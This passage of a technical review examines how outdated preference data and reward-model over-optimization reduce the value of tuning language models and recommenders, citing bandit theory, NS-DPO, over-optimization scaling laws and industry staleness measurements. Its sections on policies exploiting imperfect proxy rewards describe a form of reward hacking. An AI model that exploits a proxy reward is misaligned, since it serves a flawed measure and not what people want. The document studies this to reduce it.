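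The tests used a simulated pendulum and the simulated bodies HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose motors weakened from episode to episode, with three rates of decay and five random seeds. At every rate, the learner that kept all its data accumulated regret fastest, and both ways of dropping data reduced regret substantially. In a separate test, the motors were constant at first, and all the methods did about equally well until the decay began.

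Another test used a real remote-controlled car whose maximum throttle started to fall after 14 episodes. After 30 episodes, the learner that emptied its store could still park the car, but the learner that kept everything could not.

These results are only indirect evidence against pausing, since none of the learners paused and the effects of the actions drifted while the reward function stayed the same. Iten and colleagues also tuned the reset interval and the window, so the results show how well forgetting can work when the window is well chosen.

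### Regret at several levels of variation

Forgetting past observations increases losses when little has changed. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, measure this effect for a seller who sets the prices of two products for 1,000 periods and sees only the revenue at the prices posted. The seller loses half the squared distance between the posted prices and the best ones. Their basic algorithm adjusts prices in small steps. A second version restarts it at fixed intervals, and a third runs six copies that restart every 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 periods and gives more weight to the copies that do well. The 1,024-period copy never restarts, because the simulation lasts only 1,000 periods.

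When the best prices stayed fixed, the algorithm that never restarted had the lowest regret, and more frequent restarts increased regret. When the best prices moved a little, restarting did better, and its advantage grew when they moved more. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

In a second experiment, the best prices followed a random walk inside a unit square. Yang and colleagues set the total distance these prices moved to 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and compared their third algorithm with six others and with random pricing. A standard method that fits a smooth revenue surface to all its data did relatively well at a distance of 10, but their algorithm had a clear advantage at 40. Methods that treated each point on a grid of prices as a separate action did poorly, including two designed for changing rewards, because they spent much of their time on poor prices.

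Suppose a seller in this setting knows exactly what the best prices were $\ell$ periods ago and uses them today. If the best prices follow a random walk with steps of length $s$, the expected squared distance after $\ell$ steps is $\ell s^2$, ignoring the edges of the square, so the expected loss is $\ell s^2/2$ per period. With a lag of 50, the total loss over 1,000 periods is about 2.5 when the best prices move a total distance of 10, and about 40 when they move 40. Random pricing would lose at least 83. The loss grows sixteenfold when the movement grows fourfold, whereas a bound such as $2\ell V_T$ grows only in proportion to the budget.

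Yang and colleagues also try to make the amount of drift realistic. They fit demand curves that change over time to Walmart sales records for 54 products between 2011 and 2016, and use the curves as the simulated market. This ties the drift to data, but if two successive curves differ only because the sales figures are noisy, the difference becomes a real change in demand in the simulation.

### Varying the lag and the strength together

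None of these simulations varies the lag and the strength of optimization separately. A pause changes both, since the held policy gets older and has had fewer updates. Lee and colleagues varied the penalty that keeps the policy random, but averaged their results over it.

For the first wave path of Besbes and colleagues, an exact calculation can take the place of a simulation. Suppose a company knows the exact rewards of $\ell$ rounds ago and tilts an even split between the two actions with strength $\beta$. If the same wave also describes the rewards before round 1, the average loss per round is

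$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[1-c(\beta)\cos\frac{\pi\ell V_T}{T}\Big],\qquad c(\beta)=\frac12\int_0^{\pi}\sin\theta\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\sin\theta}{2}\Big)d\theta .$$

The factor $c(\beta)$ rises from 0 for the reference policy to 1 for the greedy one. With $T=1000$ and $V_T=3$, the total losses are:

| Lag | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=5$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 115 | 24 | 0 |
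| 50 | 318 | 138 | 56 | 35 |
| 100 | 318 | 199 | 146 | 131 |
| 250 | 318 | 462 | 526 | 543 |

Optimizing harder lowers the loss when the cosine is positive, which happens when the lag is shorter than a quarter of a cycle, $T/(2V_T)$, or 167 rounds here. With a longer lag, every increase in strength raises the loss. This is the covariance rule for tilted policies, averaged over time, since old and current rewards are positively related for lags up to a quarter of a cycle and negatively related for the next half cycle. It also explains why optimizing less hard helped in the earlier example, where two actions swapped rewards every 50 rounds and a lag of 50 was half a cycle.

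The greedy policy with a lag of 50 rounds loses 35, while the worst-case bound of $\ell(V_T+1)$ is 200. When rewards change smoothly, an old estimate picks the wrong action only for a while after the two actions' rewards cross, when they are still nearly equal. For short lags the loss therefore grows with the square of the lag, from about 1.4 for 10 rounds to 5.6 for 20. A company whose users' preferences change this smoothly would gain little by shortening an already short lag, but a lag of several months could lose a lot of reward if those preferences reverse within a year.

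## Language-model experiments on drifting preferences and over-optimization

A company that tunes a language model usually starts by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(a'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a lead of 1 in reward gives a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. In RLHF, the company trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It then tunes the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a weight $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $p$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. The best policy for the penalized objective is the exponentially tilted one with strength $\beta=1/\tau$, and its formula can be solved for the reward:

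$$r(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}+\text{constant}.$$

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model itself until the implied rewards fit the comparisons. If the comparisons are a year old, the implied reward reflects year-old preferences, and neither method corrects for this.

### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues adapt DPO to preferences that change while the company is collecting data. Each comparison $i$ has a date $t_i$, and the goal is to fit the reward at the current step $T$. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by

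$$\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1},\qquad 0<\gamma<1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 13 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Their regret bound covers policies in which each answer has $d$ numerical features and the log-odds between answers are a weighted sum of the features. Let $\theta_t$ be the vector of weights for the best KL-limited policy under the reward of step $t$. The variation budget $B$ limits how far this vector moves:

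$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|_2\le B .$$

The regret here is the shortfall in expected reward at step $T$ alone, compared with the best KL-limited policy of that step, so it is not a sum over rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. (The letter $d$ stood for a delay in an earlier section, but here it is a dimension.) The proof assumes that the reference policy's answers vary in every feature and that the number of comparisons per step stays between two fixed limits, so $n$ grows in proportion to $T$. The discount $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$ requires knowing the budget.

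At this rate, four times as much drift doubles the bound, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Son and colleagues compare this with the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for a fixed reward, at which halving the bound takes only four times as many. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound grows as $n^{1/4}$, so it guarantees nothing over long periods.

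Ignoring constants, the full theorem has a term $\sqrt{d(1-\gamma)}$ for learning from limited data and a term $\sqrt d\,B/(T(1-\gamma))$ for drift. A smaller $\gamma$, like a shorter window, increases noise but reduces staleness. The terms balance at $1-\gamma=(B/T)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt d\,(B/n)^{1/3}$. The loss per round in the bandit problem, $(KV_T/T)^{1/3}$, depends on drift and data in the same way. The slower rate of $n^{-1/4}$ therefore comes from the paper's choice of discount.

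However, no bound of this form can hold for every path that the budget allows. Suppose preferences stay fixed until the last step, then use up the whole budget in a single jump in one of two opposite directions, with equal probability. None of the $n$ comparisons contains information about the direction, so more of them can't reduce the regret, although the stated rate goes to zero. The drift term, $B/T$ times the effective length of the window, applies to change spread evenly over the period. Late changes do the most damage to a policy judged only at the end, and the budget doesn't limit how late they come.

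### What the experiments with simulated drift found

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a problem that fits the theory, with 16 actions, eight features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true weights rotated to a new direction during the middle third of the steps. NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window reached similar accuracy when its length was 33 steps, which matched the time since the change ended, but it needed more training.

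They then tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three datasets with simulated drift:

- **Opinions on global issues.** The preferences came from surveys in different countries. They matched US opinion for the first third of the steps, then moved gradually to the opinion of Germany, Japan or Brazil. On questions that weren't in the training data, NS-DPO reached an accuracy above 60 per cent and the methods that ignore dates about 55. Adding the date to each prompt did not help ordinary DPO much.
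- **General requests.** One reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain step, and another labelled the rest. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. The two models disagreed on between 50 and 100 per cent of the training pairs, depending on the run.
- **Helpfulness and safety.** The labels came from a score for helpfulness at first and a score for safety later. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than DPO.

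For sudden changes, the gap between NS-DPO and DPO reached 20 points when the change came late and affected most pairs. The two methods did about equally well when the two reward models disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, and when the reward never changed.

The weights explain much of this. With $\gamma=0.95$, the setting for the general requests, the comparisons after the switch have these shares:

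| Step of the switch | 51 | 66 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons made after the switch | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Share of total weight under NS-DPO | 93% | 84% | 65% |

Ordinary DPO mostly fits the old labels when 80 per cent of the data are old. NS-DPO would have the same problem if preferences switched in the last 13 steps, because the old comparisons would still have more than half the weight.

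In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also gave NS-DPO information that a company would lack, because they set the discount $\gamma$ with a formula that includes the step at which preferences changed. For a change at step 81, the formula gives $\gamma\approx0.76$, which puts more than 99 per cent of the weight on labels from after the change. The test on general requests is fairer, because $\gamma$ stayed at 0.95 regardless of when preferences changed.

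Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all these experiments by mixing survey answers or switching between automatic judges, so the results don't show how quickly real opinions change.

The experiments also measure accuracy on preference pairs, the share of test pairs in which the model's implied reward ranks the preferred answer higher. This is different from the reward lost. In the earlier example with 1000 responses, where the old favourite's reward fell from 1 to 0, the old reward still ranks 98.9 per cent of the pairs with unequal current rewards correctly, but a policy tuned to it with $\beta=40$ gives the old favourite 97 per cent of the time. Conversely, a model can rank many pairs wrongly and lose little reward if the answers in each pair are almost equally good.

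*PEARL* (2026) reports average reward in a simulation where some users' preferences move toward their opposite over three training epochs and then stay fixed. After ten epochs, a learner that explored during the change was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy learner, averaged over 20 seeds. The paper doesn't test preferences that drift at a constant rate forever, arguing that this is unrealistic because people settle after a transition. If people do settle, real users fit the case of a fixed variation budget. However, the experiment compares ways of gathering new feedback and doesn't test the effect of optimizing a policy harder against an old reward.

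### Two ways for a reward model to go out of date

Researchers use "stale" both when people's preferences have changed since they gave their ratings and when their preferences are the same but the language model now gives answers unlike those they rated. Either situation can make a reward model unreliable, but the two need different remedies.

*StalePO* (2026) studies the second situation in machine translation, where the standard for a good translation has stayed the same but the data is outdated. Translation companies can't afford to have people correct new outputs each time they replace the underlying model, so most of their corrections were made to an earlier system's output. These corrected translations are usually worse than the new model's on most measures of quality and better on a few.

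*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies real participants whose moral preferences shifted between questions asked at different times, and tests whether a neural network trained on someone's earlier answers makes more errors on later ones. For one group of participants, the network's errors increased over time in three of four settings, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.06$). The network never acted on its predictions, so its behaviour can't explain the increase.

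| | The policy has moved | People have moved |
|---|---|---|
| What is different now | Which answers the model gives | How good people think the answers are |
| Old comparisons | Correct, but about other answers | Wrong for some pairs |
| Effect of time on a model that nobody retunes | None | The loss can grow |
| What to do with old comparisons | Keep them, perhaps with new weights | Discount or replace them |

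In the spring-and-autumn example, the user's preferences changed. The policy would have changed instead if her preferences had stayed the same but the company had tuned the assistant so hard that it wrote explanations far longer than any she had rated. The covariance formula for tilted policies covers both cases. The experiments in the next two subsections all keep the true reward fixed and test what happens when the policy changes.

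### Over-optimization of a fixed reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a policy optimizes an imperfect estimate of it. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. A GPT-3 model was then optimized against a proxy and scored by the gold model.

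They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned and the starting policy. The gain in gold reward was close to

$$x\,(a-bx)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad x\,(a-b\log x)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. In the first formula, the gain is largest at $x=a/(2b)$ and zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the second, it peaks at $x=e^{a/b-1}$ and is zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

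They proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. Several of their other results matter for a company choosing how hard to optimize:

- With more comparisons, the gold reward was higher and over-optimization milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing.
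- A language model with six billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.
- Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.
- The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

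Noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is also normal, then the expected gold reward of an answer rises steadily with its proxy score, though more slowly when there is more noise. A fall requires errors of another kind, such as very high proxy scores for poor answers.

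DPO can over-optimize too, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimization.

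Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A company has $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference can then gain at most

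$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The ceiling depends on $M$ because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and only the average reward of the others is known. The best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by about $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the ceiling rises slowly as the dataset grows. With $p=0.01$, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises the ceiling by 37 per cent and the useful KL budget from about 5.3 to 9.9.

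In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The square-root-logarithm law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. But the ceiling stops changing with $K$ once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, so it does not by itself predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

If this law also held for changing preferences, discounting old comparisons would do little harm. With $\gamma=0.95$ over 100 steps, 10,000 comparisons have a total weight of about 2,000. If that weight is treated as a count, which is only a rough approximation, the ceiling falls by 16 per cent. This estimate calls for caution, though, because the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments only began to learn anything at about 2,000 comparisons.

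### Refreshing the reward model

A common response to over-optimization is to collect new ratings of the tuned model's answers, retrain the reward model, tune again, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this, with a fixed gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and most results are averages over eight random seeds.

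In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold rewards at divergences between about 50 and 200. Averaging the reward models of different rounds was no better than using the newest one, though averaging improved a lot with larger reward models.

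The pooling result depends on the gold model staying fixed. A comparison from round 1 is as accurate in round 4 as it was when it was made, so keeping the older data helps. If people had changed their minds between rounds, pooling would mix contradictory labels, and ordinary DPO did badly on such data in Son and colleagues' experiments. A company that pools all its comparisons should therefore check whether recent raters still agree with the older ratings.

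Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round of tuning from the original reference policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a better reward model. An intermediate method, which starts partway between the previous round's starting point and its result, improved steadily but didn't catch up. These results may also apply when preferences change, since a policy concentrated on previously preferred responses rarely produces others.

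Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the reward model without collecting new ratings, which take time and money. They observe that a reward model of limited flexibility is fitted to the answers it was trained on. When the policy moves to other answers, that fit is no longer the best the model could achieve, even with unlimited data. They therefore retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, giving a comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely than the original policy to produce its two answers.

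They scored each tuned model by how often a gold reward model preferred its answer to a reference answer. PPO in this table is the standard reinforcement-learning method with a single reward model:

| Win rate | PPO | Reweighted, two stages | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
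| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are clear for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several random seeds.

The reweighting may not be responsible for most of the improvement. Exact weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to produce than the original policy still keeps about 98 per cent of its weight. Their method also changes the KL penalty to penalize distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one seed, changing only the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three.

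They also tested standard PPO with a weaker KL penalty, which improved the gold score, but not as much as their method did. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to testing how hard to optimize against an outdated reward model. But their raters' preferences were fixed, so the result doesn't support weakening the penalty when preferences have changed.

Ackermann and colleagues' weights can't correct for a change in people's preferences. The full weight of a comparison is the probability of seeing it now divided by the probability of seeing it when the data were collected. Each probability includes the chance that a rater prefers the winning answer. Ackermann and colleagues assume that this chance is the same at both times, so it cancels. If preferences have changed, the two chances no longer cancel, and no one can calculate their ratio without asking people again.

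*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model also takes as input the language model's internal activations, which change as the policy does. It trains on pairs made up of the answers it scored highest and lowest, so it needs no new labels. The paper reports win rates 5.2 to 8.0 per cent higher on a standard chat benchmark, and 6.3 per cent higher on summaries. Because the updates use only the reward model's own scores, they add no information about what people want today. If the April user now wanted bare code, every update would still start from a reward model that gives long explanations higher scores.

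### Optimization strength against a reward that has moved

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the strength of optimization against a language-model reward that has changed over time. Son and colleagues changed the reward, but fixed the penalty weight at $\tau=0.1$ in all their language-model runs, which corresponds to $\beta=10$ on the scale of the implied reward. Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength, but their gold rewards never changed. Theory and small simulations therefore give an answer to whether stronger optimization makes drift more harmful for a language model, but no experiment has tested this directly.

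Such a test could be built from existing parts. One could train a reward model on labels from one gold model, tune language models against it to several KL divergences, and score their answers with a second gold model that represents later preferences. Mixing the two gold models in different proportions would vary the amount of drift. This would measure the reward lost on the tuned model's own answers, which accuracy on fixed pairs does not measure.

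The curve for best-of-$n$ suggests what to look for. Suppose the later reward is $c$ times the old gold reward plus a part that tuning doesn't affect, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The gain is then

$$c\,x\,(a-bx),$$

which peaks at the same distance $x$ as before. Drift of this kind makes tuning less useful but gives no reason to stop earlier. With $c$ below 0, tuning lowers the current reward from the start, as it does for the April assistant in October.

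Suppose instead that people come to dislike mainly the answers that strong tuning favours, and that this reduces the gain by $ex^2$. The peak moves to $x=a/(2(b+e))$. If $e=b$, the new peak is half as high and comes at a quarter of the original KL divergence, and a company that stopped at the old peak would have gained nothing. The same total drift could produce either result, so an experiment would have to vary which answers lose favour as well as how much the reward changes.

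## The cost of outdated models in deployed systems

Companies that sell advertising or recommend products retrain their models on a schedule and log users' clicks, so they can measure how much performance they lose when retraining is delayed. They can do this with a replay, scoring a frozen model on logged clicks from later hours or days and comparing it with a fresher version. They can also run a live A/B test, which gives two groups of users different systems at the same time. Only a live test measures how users respond to the older model's choices.

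Replays usually score predictions by log loss or AUC. Log loss penalizes click probabilities that are too high or too low, and normalized entropy divides it by the log loss of a model that always predicts the average click rate. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so random guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect ranking scores 100.

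### Delays of days and months

In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Facebook trained a model on one day of ad clicks and tested it on the following six days. Its predictions got worse as the time since training grew. Retraining daily instead of weekly lowered normalized entropy by about 1 per cent.

A newer click-prediction model seems to age more slowly. *X-split Argus* (2026) tests it in a replay with gaps of zero to four days between the last training data and the test day. The model's advantage over the production system, measured in normalized entropy, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points with each day of delay. The frozen model still received each user's latest history, so the loss came from the age of its weights. The operators now fine-tune the model daily, but data preparation, training and deployment leave the newest training data one to two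 days old by the time the updated model is in use.

Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, measured the effects of two kinds of delay at Yandex. Their system uses a large model to compute a summary of each user's history in advance, then combines it with the user's latest actions when it ranks ads. In a replay of search ads, using five-day-old summaries lost 0.38 points on a log-loss score, while using a six-month-old large model lost 3.40 points. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that retraining regularly matters much more than refreshing the summaries frequently.

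But that comparison sets six months against five days. Per day of delay, the old summaries lost 0.076 points and the old model only about 0.019 on average. Retraining would be more urgent than refreshing the summaries only if the model lost most of its 3.40 points in the first few weeks. The summaries probably also age well because Yandex uses only summaries that are at least two days out of date during training, so the system learns to work with old ones.

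### Delays of minutes and hours

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, updates some of its recommenders every few minutes. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested how often to copy newly trained parameters to the machines that serve users. They trained a model on five days of public ad data from the company Criteo, then replayed the next two days. A model that received no updates during those two days had an AUC of 79.43 per cent, compared with 79.66 when parameters were copied every five hours and 79.80 when they were copied every 30 minutes.

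Liu and colleagues also ran a seven-day live A/B test, in which a continuously trained ads model had an AUC 14 to 18 per cent higher than a batch-trained one. This relative gain is at least 30 times the one in the replay. They don't state how old the batch-trained model was, so one can't attribute the gain to any particular lag.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, explain why such delays persist. At ByteDance, more than 10 per cent of the stored parameters for users and items can change within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes over 26 minutes. To reduce the delay, they train small corrections on the serving machines.

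In Yu and colleagues' replay, an hour without updates lowered AUC by 1.29 per cent on ByteDance data and 2.24 per cent on Criteo data, compared with updates every ten minutes. The Criteo loss is nearly five times what Liu and colleagues found after two days without updates on what appears to be the same dataset. The models differed, and Yu and colleagues started every run from a checkpoint of the first day, while Liu and colleagues had trained on five days. A model that has seen little data gains from any new data, whether or not users have changed, so measured losses from delay depend a lot on the experiment.

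Fresh data can also be wrong, because a model counts an ad as a failure if it trains before a late click arrives. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) uses Twitter's ads to compare training methods that correct for this. In live experiments, revenue per thousand requests was 55 per cent higher with one of these methods than with ordinary log loss.

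### Whether the loss grows in proportion to the lag

In the worst case, the reward lost to a lag grows in proportion to the lag. One can test for this with the loss at two lags. If the loss is proportional to $\ell^q$, then

$$q=\frac{\log(L_2/L_1)}{\log(\ell_2/\ell_1)},$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses at lags $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. A value of 1 means proportional growth, and a smaller value means slower growth.

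In the *Monolith* replay, one model received updates every five hours and another received none for 48 hours. The newest training data is on average half an interval old, so the second model's lag is about ten times the first's. Their AUC was 0.14 and 0.37 points lower than that of the model updated every 30 minutes, which gives an exponent $q$ of about 0.42. If the loss had grown in proportion to the lag, it would have been about 1.4 points after 48 hours. A perfectly fresh model would score higher than the 30-minute version, so measuring against it would add the same amount to both losses and lower $q$ further.

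The intermediate results show where the growth slows:

| Interval between updates | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours | 48 hours (no updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (%) | 79.80 | 79.78 | 79.66 | 79.43 |
| Points lost per extra hour | | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

For models up to five hours old, the loss is consistent with growth in proportion to the model's age. After that it grows much more slowly, perhaps because what a model has learned about today's ads goes out of date within hours, while what it has learned about people's general interests stays useful for longer.

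The decline in *X-split Argus*, by contrast, was roughly linear over four days. This doesn't confirm the worst-case bound, because the bound limits lost reward and the paper measures log loss. For small errors, log loss grows with the square of the error. If click rates moved steadily in one direction, doubling the lag would double the error and quadruple the loss. If they wandered at random, the expected squared error would grow in proportion to the lag, as with the randomly moving prices in the previous simulations. The linear decline therefore fits random wandering better than a steady trend.

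### From prediction scores to lost reward

A model can predict badly and still choose well. Suppose two ads have click rates of 2.0 and 2.2 per cent. An old model that predicts 3.0 and 3.3 per cent is far off but picks the better ad. One that predicts 2.2 and 2.0 per cent has errors less than a fifth as large and picks the worse ad every time. (In an ad auction, the first model would still do some harm, because the predicted click rates affect what advertisers pay.)

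Yandex's results show how loosely offline accuracy and revenue are connected. In replays, the new system improved the log-loss score by 11.7 points for search ads and 3.26 points for ads on partner sites. In live tests, clicks rose by similar amounts, 2.87 per cent for search ads and 2.59 per cent on partner sites, but revenue rose by 2.26 per cent and only 0.43 per cent respectively. The live tests covered more kinds of traffic than the replays, which may explain part of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues nonetheless project revenue gains of 1.6 to 4.1 per cent from their AUC gains, using ratios from earlier studies at ByteDance itself and at Tencent, but no live test supports those projections.

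*AIGQ* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that updating a model changes what users do. It describes a system that generates suggested search queries for the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Its operators tune it by reinforcement learning, with clicks as the reward. Daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate in a ten-day live A/B test. Of these systems, it is the closest to a tuned language model.

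An exact measurement of lost clicks gives only a lower bound on the variation budget. Suppose each day is a round, a fresh model always shows the best ad, and a week-old copy loses 0.01 clicks per view. The bound of $2\ell V_T$ then implies that the largest daily change in any ad's click rate averaged at least $0.01/(2\times7)$, or about 0.0007. The true average could be much larger, because changes that leave the best ad in place lose no clicks.

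The source of the change is also uncertain. *Mitigating Divergence of Latent Factors via Dual Ascent* (2021), on Yahoo's native ads, notes that a marketplace can contain hundreds of thousands of ads, with new ones constantly replacing old ones. The Twitter study also cites seasons and changes to ad campaigns. An old model may therefore fail because it wasn't trained on the newer ads, even if users' tastes haven't changed. Testing it only on ads that existed when it was trained would separate out part of this effect. Platforms may also have influenced the tastes they measure, and a replay can't detect this because its logs contain only what the deployed system showed.

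### Ratings of language models over time

The best evidence that judgments of language models change comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 per cent over the period.

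The rise was 2.30 points a month when the same voter, identified by network address, judged the same pair more than a month apart, so a changing crowd of voters can't fully explain it. Harder prompts don't seem to explain it either, because adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length lowered the estimate only to 1.57, although the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as the models around them improve, but they can't distinguish this from closer reading, which would also produce more rejections.

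The ranking of the models barely changed. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but among voters who picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

This kind of drift may not harm a policy that picks the best answer, since a fall shared by all answers doesn't change which one is best. A company that trains on comparisons is therefore less exposed to it than one that trains on thumbs-up ratings or filters answers by a fixed standard of quality.

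The stable ranking is weaker evidence that voters' tastes in particular kinds of answer stayed the same. If voters came to prefer bare code to long explanations, one model might win more often on some prompts and less often on others while its overall share of wins stayed the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure can hide changes that cancel out.

They also show how to correct for the shared part of the drift. For 18 models, they estimated each month's shift in harshness from pairs that didn't include the model and subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could go further and measure the drift of each answer directly by having raters judge the same saved answers every few months, which none of the recommender studies does.

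In repeated surveys, it is hard to tell drift from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They changed their answer to a repeated question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time explained little of the disagreement. The study also covered only about two weeks, which is short compared with the age of most preference data that a company might reuse.

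### The age of preference data

The lag of a tuned language model depends on when people gave the ratings, which may be long before the company tuned the model. The Arena log that Chen and colleagues used contains votes from 24 April 2023 to 14 August 2024. A company that tuned a model on it in October 2026 would be using votes between 26 and 41 months old, while the recommenders above have lags of minutes to months.

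The publication date of a dataset gives only the minimum lag. The oldest votes in this log were almost 16 months old when the log was published. Each vote has a timestamp, so a company could give recent votes more weight, as in the discounted version of DPO that Son and colleagues tested. With only a publication date, it could discount the dataset as a whole but couldn't tell the old comparisons from the new ones.
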